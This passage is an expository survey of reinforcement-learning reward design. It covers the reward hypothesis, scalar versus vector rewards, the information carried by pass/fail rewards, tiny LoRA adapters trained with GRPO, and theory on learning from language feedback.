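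Researchers knew this kind of repair long before the recent debate. In the 1996 paper *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer writes rewards that depend on the past as formulas in temporal logic, and an algorithm automatically adds the relevant history to the state. For example, if a robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only when someone has asked for it, the state must record the request. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to detect when a state lacks information the task requires.

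Adding memory to the state can also let a Markov reward express some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a learner that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total. But if the designer dislikes variation strongly enough, the best policy is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The learner can only follow this policy if it remembers the first reward. Once the state records that reward, a Markov reward can make the cautious policy optimal.

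Adding past choices to the state may make the number of states grow quickly. Remembering ten earlier choices between two flavours requires 1,024 versions of the next state, though a designer can often keep just a summary, such as whether any lemon cake is out yet. Language models mostly avoid this problem because the text so far is part of the state. A checker can score the finished answer as a whole, giving it a 1 only if its two halves fit together. The two-shelf example therefore shows a limit on what separate rewards for separate steps can express, but not on an outcome reward for a whole rollout.

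In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what a learner could do as well as what it does. Much of this result depends on the rewards being Markov, and the title should be read with that restriction in mind. More memory removes some of these obstacles, but it doesn't tell a designer how to compare two values that she considers incomparable.

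### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) claims that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. A footnote distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward can express any goal.

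The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, and then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together because winning required all of them. But Go has one clear objective, so AlphaZero's success is little evidence that a single number can represent conflicting goals.

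In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward could produce some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others, but they object to the assumption that the reward is a scalar. They argue that because most tasks outside board games involve several objectives, a learner should receive a separate number for each, in a list called a vector reward.

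Silver and colleagues said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose one driving style scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a moderate one scores 4 and 4. With equal weights, their combined scores are 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights raise one of the extremes above 5 and leave the moderate style at 4, so no weighting selects it, even though most passengers would.

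One number can still express that choice if the designer scores each trip by the lower of its two marks. The moderate style then gets 4 and the extremes get 0. The difficulty is therefore with weighted sums, not with scalars in general. With this scoring, though, the learner may need to remember how it is doing on both objectives during a trip, as it did in the bakery. The best choice also depends on whether each trip counts separately. If averages over many trips count instead, alternating between the two extremes gives an average of 5 on each objective, better than the moderate style on both.

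A strict order of priority is a harder case. If safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, no increase in speed can compensate for the slightest loss of safety. This violates continuity, because no added risk of a crash, however small, is worth taking for a faster journey. Vamplew and colleagues note that a scalar cannot represent such an ordering. Few people consistently rank safety this way, though, since anyone who takes a taxi to save time accepts a small risk of an accident.

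In practice, designers often settle for an approximation. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for search agents, which look up information to answer questions. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in retrieving the right material, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer earns at least 1 and a completely wrong one at most 0.25, so the correct answer always ranks higher. But a half-correct answer with perfect retrieval earns 0.75, more than the 0.6 earned by a better answer with no retrieval progress. The researchers chose the weight after applying several candidates to saved rollouts and checking how each changed the rankings. Combining the two scores into one number made their decision about how much retrieval was worth easy to apply, but hard to see in the resulting reward.

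### When the trade-off has to happen

A vector reward postpones this decision. A car that receives separate numbers for speed and safety still has to choose how fast to drive, so it needs a rule for comparing pairs of numbers. Vamplew and colleagues use a utility function, which the agent applies when it acts. If the rule satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, following it is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single number.

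Much of the dispute is therefore about who makes the trade-off between objectives, and when. With a scalar reward, the designer makes it before training. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this is often too early, because priorities change, and that it often leaves the decision to the wrong person. The engineers who build a self-driving car, for example, are usually not experts in ethics or law. They propose that the agent learn policies for many possible trade-offs, and that an overseer then select one, review the results and adjust the choice.

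Suppose a car can take one route that scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, or another that scores 5 and 7. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety, the totals are 7.0 and 5.4, so the car takes the first route. If the owner later changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the totals become 4.5 and 6.4, and the second route is better. A learner that kept the separate scores can calculate the new totals immediately, while one that received only 7.0 and 5.4 must drive the routes again to find them.

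An agent can act without a complete ranking of its options. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. An agent that tracks its objectives separately could detect that the right trade-off is unknown, then ask a human or shut down. A scalar reward designed without this situation in mind would still rank the options, but the ranking would not reflect anyone's judgement.

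Silver and colleagues have a reasonable response. They treat problems with several objectives as special cases and hold that a solution to the general problem will cover them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. Which problem is more general depends on what is already fixed. Once someone has settled on a complete and consistent set of preferences, a scalar ranks the outcomes as well as a vector does. Before that, a vector lets them choose between trade-offs later, but the agent has to learn good behaviour for more than one.

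The two sides also interpret the same biological facts differently. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the relative value of these drives isn't fixed, since the brain values food more as hunger rises. However, a scalar reward can account for such changes if the state includes how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that evolution selects for reproductive success alone and still produced animals with several drives, which suggests that a learner with one external reward could develop several internal ones. They consider it more practical to build in the internal rewards from the start.

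Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case on safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and might eventually quarry stone and found a company to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes all the world's resources. A longer list of objectives might not prevent this, because it could leave out the one that mattered, and they admit that their approach offers no guarantee. But separate numbers would at least let an overseer see what the agent was sacrificing for pebbles.

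The position of Abel and colleagues (2024) seems the most defensible. They recommend that researchers keep using rewards, learn what each of the five axioms excludes, and stay open to other ways of stating a goal, such as constraints or logical formulas.

### What the learner needs to be told

None of these results concerns how quickly a learner improves. The representation theorems start from existing preferences and prove that a number can rank outcomes in the same order. The 2021 paper on Markov rewards distinguishes using reward to define the task from using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the learner find a solution, and it analyses only the first. *Reward is enough* explicitly offers no guarantee of sample efficiency. In discussing whether the reward signal carries too little information, it notes that an effective agent may also learn from its other observations.

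Rejecting the reward hypothesis would not show that the Stanford argument is right either. A baker with two goals that can't be compared, taste and cost, could still receive only two scores for each cake, with no other feedback.

Even if the hypothesis holds and the cake judge's preferences satisfy all five axioms, so that one number captures her goal exactly, it doesn't follow that she should tell the baker only that number.

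## How much information a reward carries

The judge's "4/5" leaves out her remarks about the cherries. Information theory can measure how much such a score conveys in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most 1 bit. Under fairly general conditions, the same limit applies to the update that a training algorithm computes from that reward, however large the model is.

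### The one-bit bound

A mathematics problem has one correct answer, S, which is unknown to the learner. The policy generates a rollout τ, and a checker returns a reward r, which is 1 if the rollout ends with S and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then computes an update g. The mutual information I(g; S) is the average number of bits that g reveals about S. The bound on this quantity follows in four steps.

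1. The algorithm computes g from τ and r, so g cannot reveal more about S than τ and r do together: I(g; S) ≤ I(τ, r; S). This rule is the data-processing inequality. A photocopy can lose details of the original, but it cannot add any.
2. The information in τ and r splits into two parts, what the rollout reveals by itself and what the reward adds for someone who has already read the rollout: I(τ, r; S) = I(τ; S) + I(r; S | τ).
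3. The first part is zero, because the policy wrote the rollout without access to S, using only its weights and chance. The weights may reflect what earlier training taught the model about S, but the calculation counts only what the new rollout adds.
4. The second part cannot exceed the uncertainty about the reward before the checker ran. The measure of that uncertainty is the entropy, H(r).

Together these give I(g; S) ≤ H(r). If the rollout succeeds with probability p, the entropy is

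H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) includes a short proof that a pass/fail reward carries the most information, 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. As the pass rate moves away from 50%, the result becomes easier to predict and therefore less informative.

For example, if the learner considers eight answers equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/8. A reward of 1 identifies the answer and provides 3 bits. A reward of 0 leaves seven candidates and provides log₂(8/7) bits, about 0.19. The average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits, which matches the entropy formula for p = 1/8.

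| Success rate | Most information in one right-or-wrong reward | Chance that eight attempts give GRPO an update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 25% | 0.811 bits | 90% |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.8% |

The last column is the probability that the eight rewards are not all equal, since GRPO makes no update when they are. *Knapsack RL* (2025) uses the same probability to work out how many attempts a problem needs. A problem with a 1% success rate needs 69 attempts for an even chance of any update, and one with a 0.1% success rate needs 693. Eight failures on a hard problem do carry a little information, because they rule out the answers the model tried, but GRPO doesn't use it.

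### Why a huge gradient adds no bits

A reward of 0 or 1 adds at most one bit of information to an update, even though an update to a large model is a list of billions of numbers. Given the weights and the rollout, the algorithm could compute two complete updates before the checker runs, one for each reward. The checker's verdict only selects between them, so someone who already had both updates would learn only the verdict from seeing which one was chosen.

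John Schulman makes this argument for policy gradients in general in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The direction of a rollout's update depends on the rollout and the weights, neither of which contains new information about the unknown reward function. Any new information must therefore come from the advantage, which multiplies that direction. If the advantage can take B distinct values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the number of weights.

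The rest of the detail in the list comes from the model's random choices while writing, and only more rollouts can average out their effects.

### Several attempts at one question

GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. When the question has a single correct answer, eight attempts provide fewer than eight bits. Suppose the attempts end with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20 and 20. Either one of the four distinct answers is correct or none is, so the rewards can form only five patterns and carry at most log₂ 5 bits, about 2.3.

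A group of rollouts with M distinct final answers carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. The limit is 3.2 bits for eight different answers and 1 bit for eight identical ones. The actual amount is often much lower. If 1,000 answers are equally likely and the model tries eight of them, there is a 0.8% chance that any is right, and the group provides about 0.09 bits.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser count of k · H(R) bits for k attempts at a problem, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward. This would be exact if the rewards were independent, but two attempts that both end with 12 must receive the same reward, so the second adds no information about the answer. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt on each of many problems to estimate how good a version of a model is, because repeated attempts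 at the same problem provide less information.

The group bound applies only when there is one correct answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so eight distinct programs could pass or fail in any of 256 combinations, and the limit is again 8 bits. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change any of these limits, because the algorithm computes the average from rewards it already has.

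### From bits per rollout to whole training runs

Schulman was interested in bits because he wanted to know how much of a model needs to change during reinforcement learning. His experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Each large table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed number, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. Their width is the adapter's rank. At the smallest rank, 1, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million trainable numbers.

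One of the runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters as there were bits, and Schulman cites earlier research showing that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. He therefore expected the adapter to have ample room, and it reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, as far as the noisy results could show. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each supplied less than a megabyte.

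These totals are upper limits. If every problem in Schulman's run had a single correct answer, the 32 attempts at each problem carried at most log₂ 33 bits, or about 5, so the 10,000 problems supplied at most about 50,000 bits. Success rates far from 50% would reduce the total further.

Small adapters were also enough in other experiments. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the resulting reasoning models were competitive with strong models trained by reinforcement learning. But an adapter's size is an unreliable measure of how much a model has learned. In the GRPO experiments in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), adapters performed about equally well at low ranks, but their performance collapsed abruptly at high ranks, where they had the most parameters. The structure of the changes an adapter allows therefore matters as well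 as its number of parameters, so the success of rank 1 is consistent with the bit count but doesn't confirm it.

### The comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same count to reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text.

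Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn at most that much from each token. A trained model can predict most of that information from context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that use tools, Ord considers a million tokens per rollout a reasonable guess. Overall, he estimates that pretraining provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of training as reinforcement learning.

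Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. He allows roughly 30 bits per parameter, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. That is generous compared with the 2 bits per parameter in Schulman's article, at which the model could retain only about 0.2 bits per token. The check therefore doesn't really support Ord's figure, but his broad conclusion still holds, because 0.2 is 2,000 times as much as 0.0001.

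Rollout length is only one of two reasons for the gap. The information obtained from a given amount of computing is a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A sample is a token in pretraining and a whole rollout in reinforcement learning. Longer rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and a success rate far from 50% reduces the number of bits per sample. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens and a success rate of 1%, a model receives at most 0.081 bits per rollout, or about 0.000008 bits per token. That is about 1/370,000 of Ord's figure for pretraining, and about a twelfth of the maximum for rollouts of the same length with a 50% success rate.

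The second factor also explains some common practices. Developers apply reinforcement learning to models that pretraining has made fairly capable, and they try to choose problems of intermediate difficulty. Programs that learn board games by playing against copies of themselves get that difficulty automatically, because an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

### What a correct example is worth

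Being told a correct answer is most valuable when the model was unlikely to find it. If the model's success rate is p, a supplied correct answer provides log₂(1/p) bits. At a 50% success rate this is 1 bit, the same as one reward. At 1% the answer provides 6.6 bits and a reward 0.081, and at 0.1% the answer provides about 10 bits and a reward 0.011. The 0.1% case is like guessing among 1,000 equally likely answers, where being told the right one provides log₂ 1,000 bits because it leaves only one possibility, while a wrong guess leaves 999.

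This formula doesn't contain the length of the example. A worked solution may run to a thousand tokens and take hundreds of bits to write down, but many other solutions would have been equally correct. The choice among them reflects the writer's style and gives the learner no information about which solutions are correct. Schulman says that a reward carries a roughly fixed number of bits, while the number in a supervised example grows with its length. This is accurate if we count all the information in the text, but the example's advantage is usually much smaller if we count only information about success.

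The advantage disappears if the learner has to find the example by itself. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce one correct solution. That solution's 10 bits average 0.010 bits per attempt, slightly less than the 0.011 bits in each reward. The two are close because the first term of the entropy formula, p log₂(1/p), is the information from successes, and the second term, the information from failures, is small. Training the model to imitate its successful rollouts uses only the information from successes.

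An example therefore saves the learner the thousand attempts when someone else, such as a textbook author or a more capable model, has already done the search.

### Where the bound stops

The one-bit limit applies when each rollout gets a single right-or-wrong reward. A finer scale raises the limit, though perhaps not by much in practice. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. If each step is rewarded separately, the limit rises with the number of steps. A written critique can contain far more than one bit, and the derivation of the limit does not cover algorithms that compute their updates from the critique.

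The derivation also assumes, in its third step, that the rollout is independent of the answer. This holds when a model works through a problem alone, but not when it can use tools, because their output becomes part of the rollout. In one of the tasks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), a model translates questions into a database language and can query the database for up to five turns before giving its final translation. Each response reveals something about the database. A program that prints "expected 12, got 7" reveals the answer itself. In these cases I(τ; S) is above zero, and the whole update may carry many more bits than the reward.

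A policy gradient still makes poor use of these bits. When the model reads "expected 12" and writes a correction, the update makes that correction more or less likely depending on the rollout's advantage, which is computed from the reward. If every rollout earned the same reward, the updates would average to zero, as a baseline's contribution does, whatever the tools had printed. The algorithm therefore learns systematically from the tools' output only where that output affects success.

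Thinking Machines acknowledges that one bit per episode is not a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning and may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict what it will observe could learn much more from the same episode. This supports the Stanford argument that the limit belongs to a family of algorithms. The researcher who acknowledged this had used the limit to defend small adapters, not to criticise the algorithms.

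### Amount and relevance

The bit counts are hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning improves language models, often producing clear gains within tens of updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per update, so the rewards from ten updates of that size carry at most 5,120 bits. Ten updates of pretraining process far more information but produce almost no visible improvement. If only the number of bits mattered, the ten pretraining updates would improve the model more.

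The usual reply to the pessimists is that rewards provide much less information than pretraining, but a larger share of it is useful for the task. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including spelling variants, page numbers and personal opinions, and the model gets better at solving equations only as a side effect. On this view, a reward for solving an equation correctly is more useful because it concerns exactly what the developer wants.

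The distinction between how much information a learner gets and how useful it is predates the debate about language models. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) compare reinforcement learning with communication engineering, where the aim is to send as many bits per second as possible. A reinforcement learner needs bits only as a means to reward, so it has to weigh how useful a piece of information is against what it must give up to get it. Ord likewise concedes that much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little value to anyone.

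*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) separates the information that data supplies from the information a model usefully absorbs. It measures the first by counting the bits the model needs to encode the training labels as it learns from them, then subtracts the bits the fully trained model would still need for the same labels. The difference is what the model learned that also helps with new examples. A thousand tosses of a fair coin supply 1,000 bits, but seeing them doesn't help predict the next toss, so the difference is zero.

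Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a policy gradient separates useful bits from the rest because it contrasts successes with failures, so features unrelated to success cancel out over many rollouts. A worked solution without a reward lacks this contrast, so a model that imitates it has to copy both the method and the writer's mannerisms. They tested one consequence of this hypothesis, that a model trained by reward should need much less room to store what it learns.

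### How small a useful change can be

To measure this, Morris and colleagues shrank the adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each table of weights into its main components, and training adjusts how a few of them combine. A short list of trainable numbers controls the adjustment through fixed random tables, and all layers can share the list. In the extreme case, training changes a single number that affects every layer.

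Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, after GRPO training with only 13 trainable parameters. These parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 rollouts and up to 90,000 bits of reward. At least in this setup, everything the model learned from those rewards had to fit in the 208 bits of trainable parameters.

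| Trainable numbers | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Another table in the same paper lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of less than 4 points rather than 15. The 88.2% baseline comes from other researchers' work. Results on harder problems are better evidence. On average across six collections of harder mathematics problems, the model scored 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trainable numbers and 55.2% when training changed all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the full improvement, and training 196 produced 87%.

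The 26 bytes adjust a model that already contains a great deal of mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge before training and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The results also depend on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make it easier to adjust. All the experiments were in mathematics.

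Reinforcement learning also changes models very little by other measures. In the runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it moved the weights about one-seventh as far as supervised training did but produced a larger gain. No single weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. Billions of changes this small could still encode a lot of information, though.

The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. The worked solutions came from outside the model, so imitation also required it to adopt an unfamiliar way of writing. Zhu and colleagues removed that difficulty by having the model write its own solutions. They first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, then used distillation, training a student model to match the teacher's output probabilities for every token the student wrote. With a TinyLoRA adapter, the student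 earned rewards about 10% higher on mathematics than a model trained directly on reward for the same number of steps.

A tiny adapter can therefore benefit from feedback on every token, provided the feedback concerns the student's own outputs and comes from a competent source. A reward is not better simply because it carries few bits. The comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, in which it had already searched for good solutions using ordinary rewards.

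### Slow learning from an adequate signal

The small adapters count against the idea that scalar rewards make learning slow because they carry so little information. If 208 bits are enough to store most of an improvement and a training run offers tens of thousands, the slowness came from something other than the limit on bits per rollout, such as noise in the updates or the way the algorithm uses the rewards.

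Kulkarni and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. They kept the TinyLoRA adapters but replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. The program chooses values for a handful of trainable numbers, runs the resulting model on a batch of problems, and counts how many it solves. It then fits a statistical model to all the counts so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. It never computes a gradient, and it doesn't use information about which problems were solved.

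The search receives less information per attempt than GRPO, though both learn only from right-or-wrong results. For a batch of 64 problems, the search receives only the number of correct answers, which carries at most about 6 bits, while GRPO receives the 64 separate results, which carry up to 64 bits. Yet on average over the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, roughly one-fiftieth of the 101,000 that GRPO used.

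Some of the difference arises because the search could directly improve the accuracy that the researchers measured, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, while GRPO has to train on randomly sampled text. The researchers also narrowed the search to values that GRPO could have reached. The clearest results concern adapters with at most four trainable numbers, and on several models both methods gained so little that the difference was under one point. Nobody could search billions of weights this way. But for these small adapters, the experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of how much information the reward can carry, which bit counts do not, and the algorithm mattered far more.

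The amount of information in a reward matters most when the model lacks a fact that it can't learn by adjusting its existing behavior. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits. A model that has never seen the number has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, so the reward for each guess carries, on average, about 3.5 billionths of a bit. A sentence containing the number provides all 33 bits at once. Turing's pupil lacked the text of "Casabianca" in the same way, and a programming agent lacks a function's new name when its code fails because a library has renamed the function. The error message may contain the new name, while a reward of 0 shows only that the attempt failed.

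## How much richer feedback can save in theory

An error message that contains a function's new name can replace billions of guesses, but most comments help less. To work out how much a kind of feedback saves, theorists count the attempts a learner needs on the same task with and without it. One of the simplest comparisons doesn't involve language.

### One payoff or all of them

In the bandit problem, a gambler plays one of K slot machines in each of T rounds. Each machine pays between 0 and 1 per round, with an average the gambler does not know. Regret is what the gambler would have earned by always playing the best machine, minus what they earned. If the best machine pays 0.6 on average and the gambler collects 550 in 1,000 rounds, the regret is 50, or 0.05 per round.

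If the gambler sees only the payoff of the chosen machine, the worst-case regret of the best strategies grows in proportion to √(KT). If the gambler also sees what every other machine would have paid in that round, it grows in proportion to √(T log K). The average regret per round is the total divided by T, so, ignoring constants, bringing it down to ε takes K/ε² rounds when the gambler sees one payoff and (log K)/ε² when the gambler sees all of them. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with 1,000 machines, seeing every payoff cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about 145. For ε = 0.1, the number falls from 100,000 to roughly 690.

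The difference comes from how often the gambler can measure each machine. Estimating a noisy average to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations. A gambler who sees one payoff per round has to collect those observations separately for each machine, while one who sees all the payoffs measures every machine at once. The logarithm appears because with more machines, a mediocre one is more likely to look good by luck.

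The judge's "4/5" is like the payoff of a single machine, because it concerns only the cake the baker made. Her request for more cherries also gives the baker information about cakes that don't exist yet. The gambler who sees all the payoffs still receives only numbers, but this feedback is richer because it covers options the gambler did not choose.

Feedback graphs describe the cases in between. The graph has an arrow from one option to another if choosing the first reveals the payoff of the second. Suppose 1,000 recipes fall into 20 families, and tasting one cake reveals how good every recipe in its family is. The regret over T rounds is then of order √(20T), ignoring logarithms, so the baker needs about a fiftieth as many rounds to reach the same average regret as with 1,000 unrelated recipes. All these rates are for the worst case, in which the learner knows of no other connection between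 the options. A baker who knows that similar recipes taste similar can also generalise from ordinary scores.

### Comments with the reward hidden

A theory of language feedback has to describe what a comment rules out, because a written comment does not list the payoffs it reveals. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this by hiding the reward from the learner completely. In each round the learner takes an action and receives only text, though regret still measures its performance by the action's reward.

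The learner reasons about hypotheses instead. A hypothesis is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow. In a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe the user's tastes. The learner must work out which actions would earn reward under a hypothesis, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this. The learner doesn't need to predict the exact comments a hypothesis would produce.

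A hypothesis verifier checks whether feedback contradicts a hypothesis, but not whether the hypothesis is true. Given an action a, the feedback o and a hypothesis η, it returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and is told "match" or "miss". A match rules out probability 0, but a miss rules out nothing, since all three coins can land tails. If the feedback includes a comment that the coin seems to favour tails, a verifier that understands the comment can also reject 0.5.

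Xu and colleagues introduce the transfer eluder dimension to measure how much such comments help. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the previous ones. A small value means a few comments are enough to settle the rewards of all the other actions. The name comes from the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that observe rewards directly.

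Formally, an action a is independent of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ at tolerance ε if there are two hypotheses, η and η′, such that

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²  and  |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

Here E averages over the feedback o that the learner would receive if η′ were true, ℓ_min is the lowest average loss any hypothesis achieves on that feedback, and r_η is the reward according to η. The left condition means that η explains the earlier comments almost as well as the best hypothesis does. The right condition means that η and η′ still assign different rewards to a. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of the ones before it, at some shared tolerance of at least ε.

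### Five steps with ten options

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a mathematics problem whose solution is a sequence of L steps, with S possible choices at each step. The hidden reward is 1 for the one correct sequence and 0 for any other. With ten choices and five steps, the problem resembles a combination lock with five dials.

| Feedback after each attempt | Order of complexity | Ten choices, five steps |
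|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

Suppose the correct sequence is 4-1-7-3-9. A learner whose feedback shows only whether the whole sequence is right eliminates one possibility with each failure and needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If the feedback also shows where the first mistake is, the learner can change the first digit until it tries 4 and the first mistake moves to a later position. It then keeps the 4 and works on the next wrong digit in the same way. Each digit takes at most nine wrong guesses, so the learner needs no more than 46 attempts, including the correct one.

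With corrections, the learner tries 0-0-0-0-0 and learns that the first digit should be 4, then tries 4-0-0-0-0 and learns that the second should be 1. Each failed attempt reveals one correct digit, so the learner succeeds by the sixth attempt. This limit would be the same with ten thousand choices per step instead of ten.

The largest saving in the table, from 100,000 to 50, comes from feedback that a grader could report as a single number, a score from 0 to 5 that counts the correct steps before the first mistake. With this score, a learner's first guess at the lock yields about 0.52 bits of information, compared with 0.00018 bits if the grader reports only success or failure.

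The learner does have to know what the score means. A score of 2 means the first two steps are right and the third is wrong, but a policy gradient that turned the score into one advantage for the whole rollout would not use that information.

Another of Xu and colleagues' examples is a hidden string of zeros and ones. With 20 positions, there are more than a million possible strings. If the feedback marks every position of an attempt as right or wrong, the transfer eluder dimension is 1, because the learner only has to flip the positions marked wrong. The marks are much less informative when each position has many options, because ruling out one option leaves all the others open.

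These examples assume that the learner starts with no information about which choices are likely to be right, but a pretrained language model usually has some. If a model gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, independently, 33% of its attempts are correct. It needs about three attempts on average to produce a correct solution without help, or 2.25 if each failure is followed by feedback locating the first mistake and the model retries from there. The difference is much larger on longer tasks. With 100 steps and 95% accuracy on each, only 0.6% of attempts are correct, so the model needs about 169 attempts without help and about 6 with that feedback. On these assumptions, locating errors matters far more for a research agent with a long log than for a short calculation.

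### From comments to choices

Even when the comments contain enough information, a learner still needs a way to choose what to try next. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. In each round, if some action would be best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. The learner then either earns a high reward or gets feedback that may show the hypothesis is wrong.

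For T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D

up to logarithmic factors. D is the transfer eluder dimension, and N counts the hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish at a chosen resolution. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero as T grows, provided D and log N don't grow too quickly.

The bound grows as T^(3/4), faster than the √T bound for the bandit problem, so halving its per-round average takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for √T. Xu and colleagues attribute the faster growth to their weak assumptions about the verifier's loss, and they recover the √T rate when the loss is a squared error. In the general case, the benefit of language has to come from a much smaller D, as it does for the combination lock.

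The practical version of HELiX uses one call to a language model to produce several hypotheses and the best action under each. A model then scores every action under every hypothesis. HELiX picks an action that scores highest under every hypothesis if there is one, and otherwise an action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

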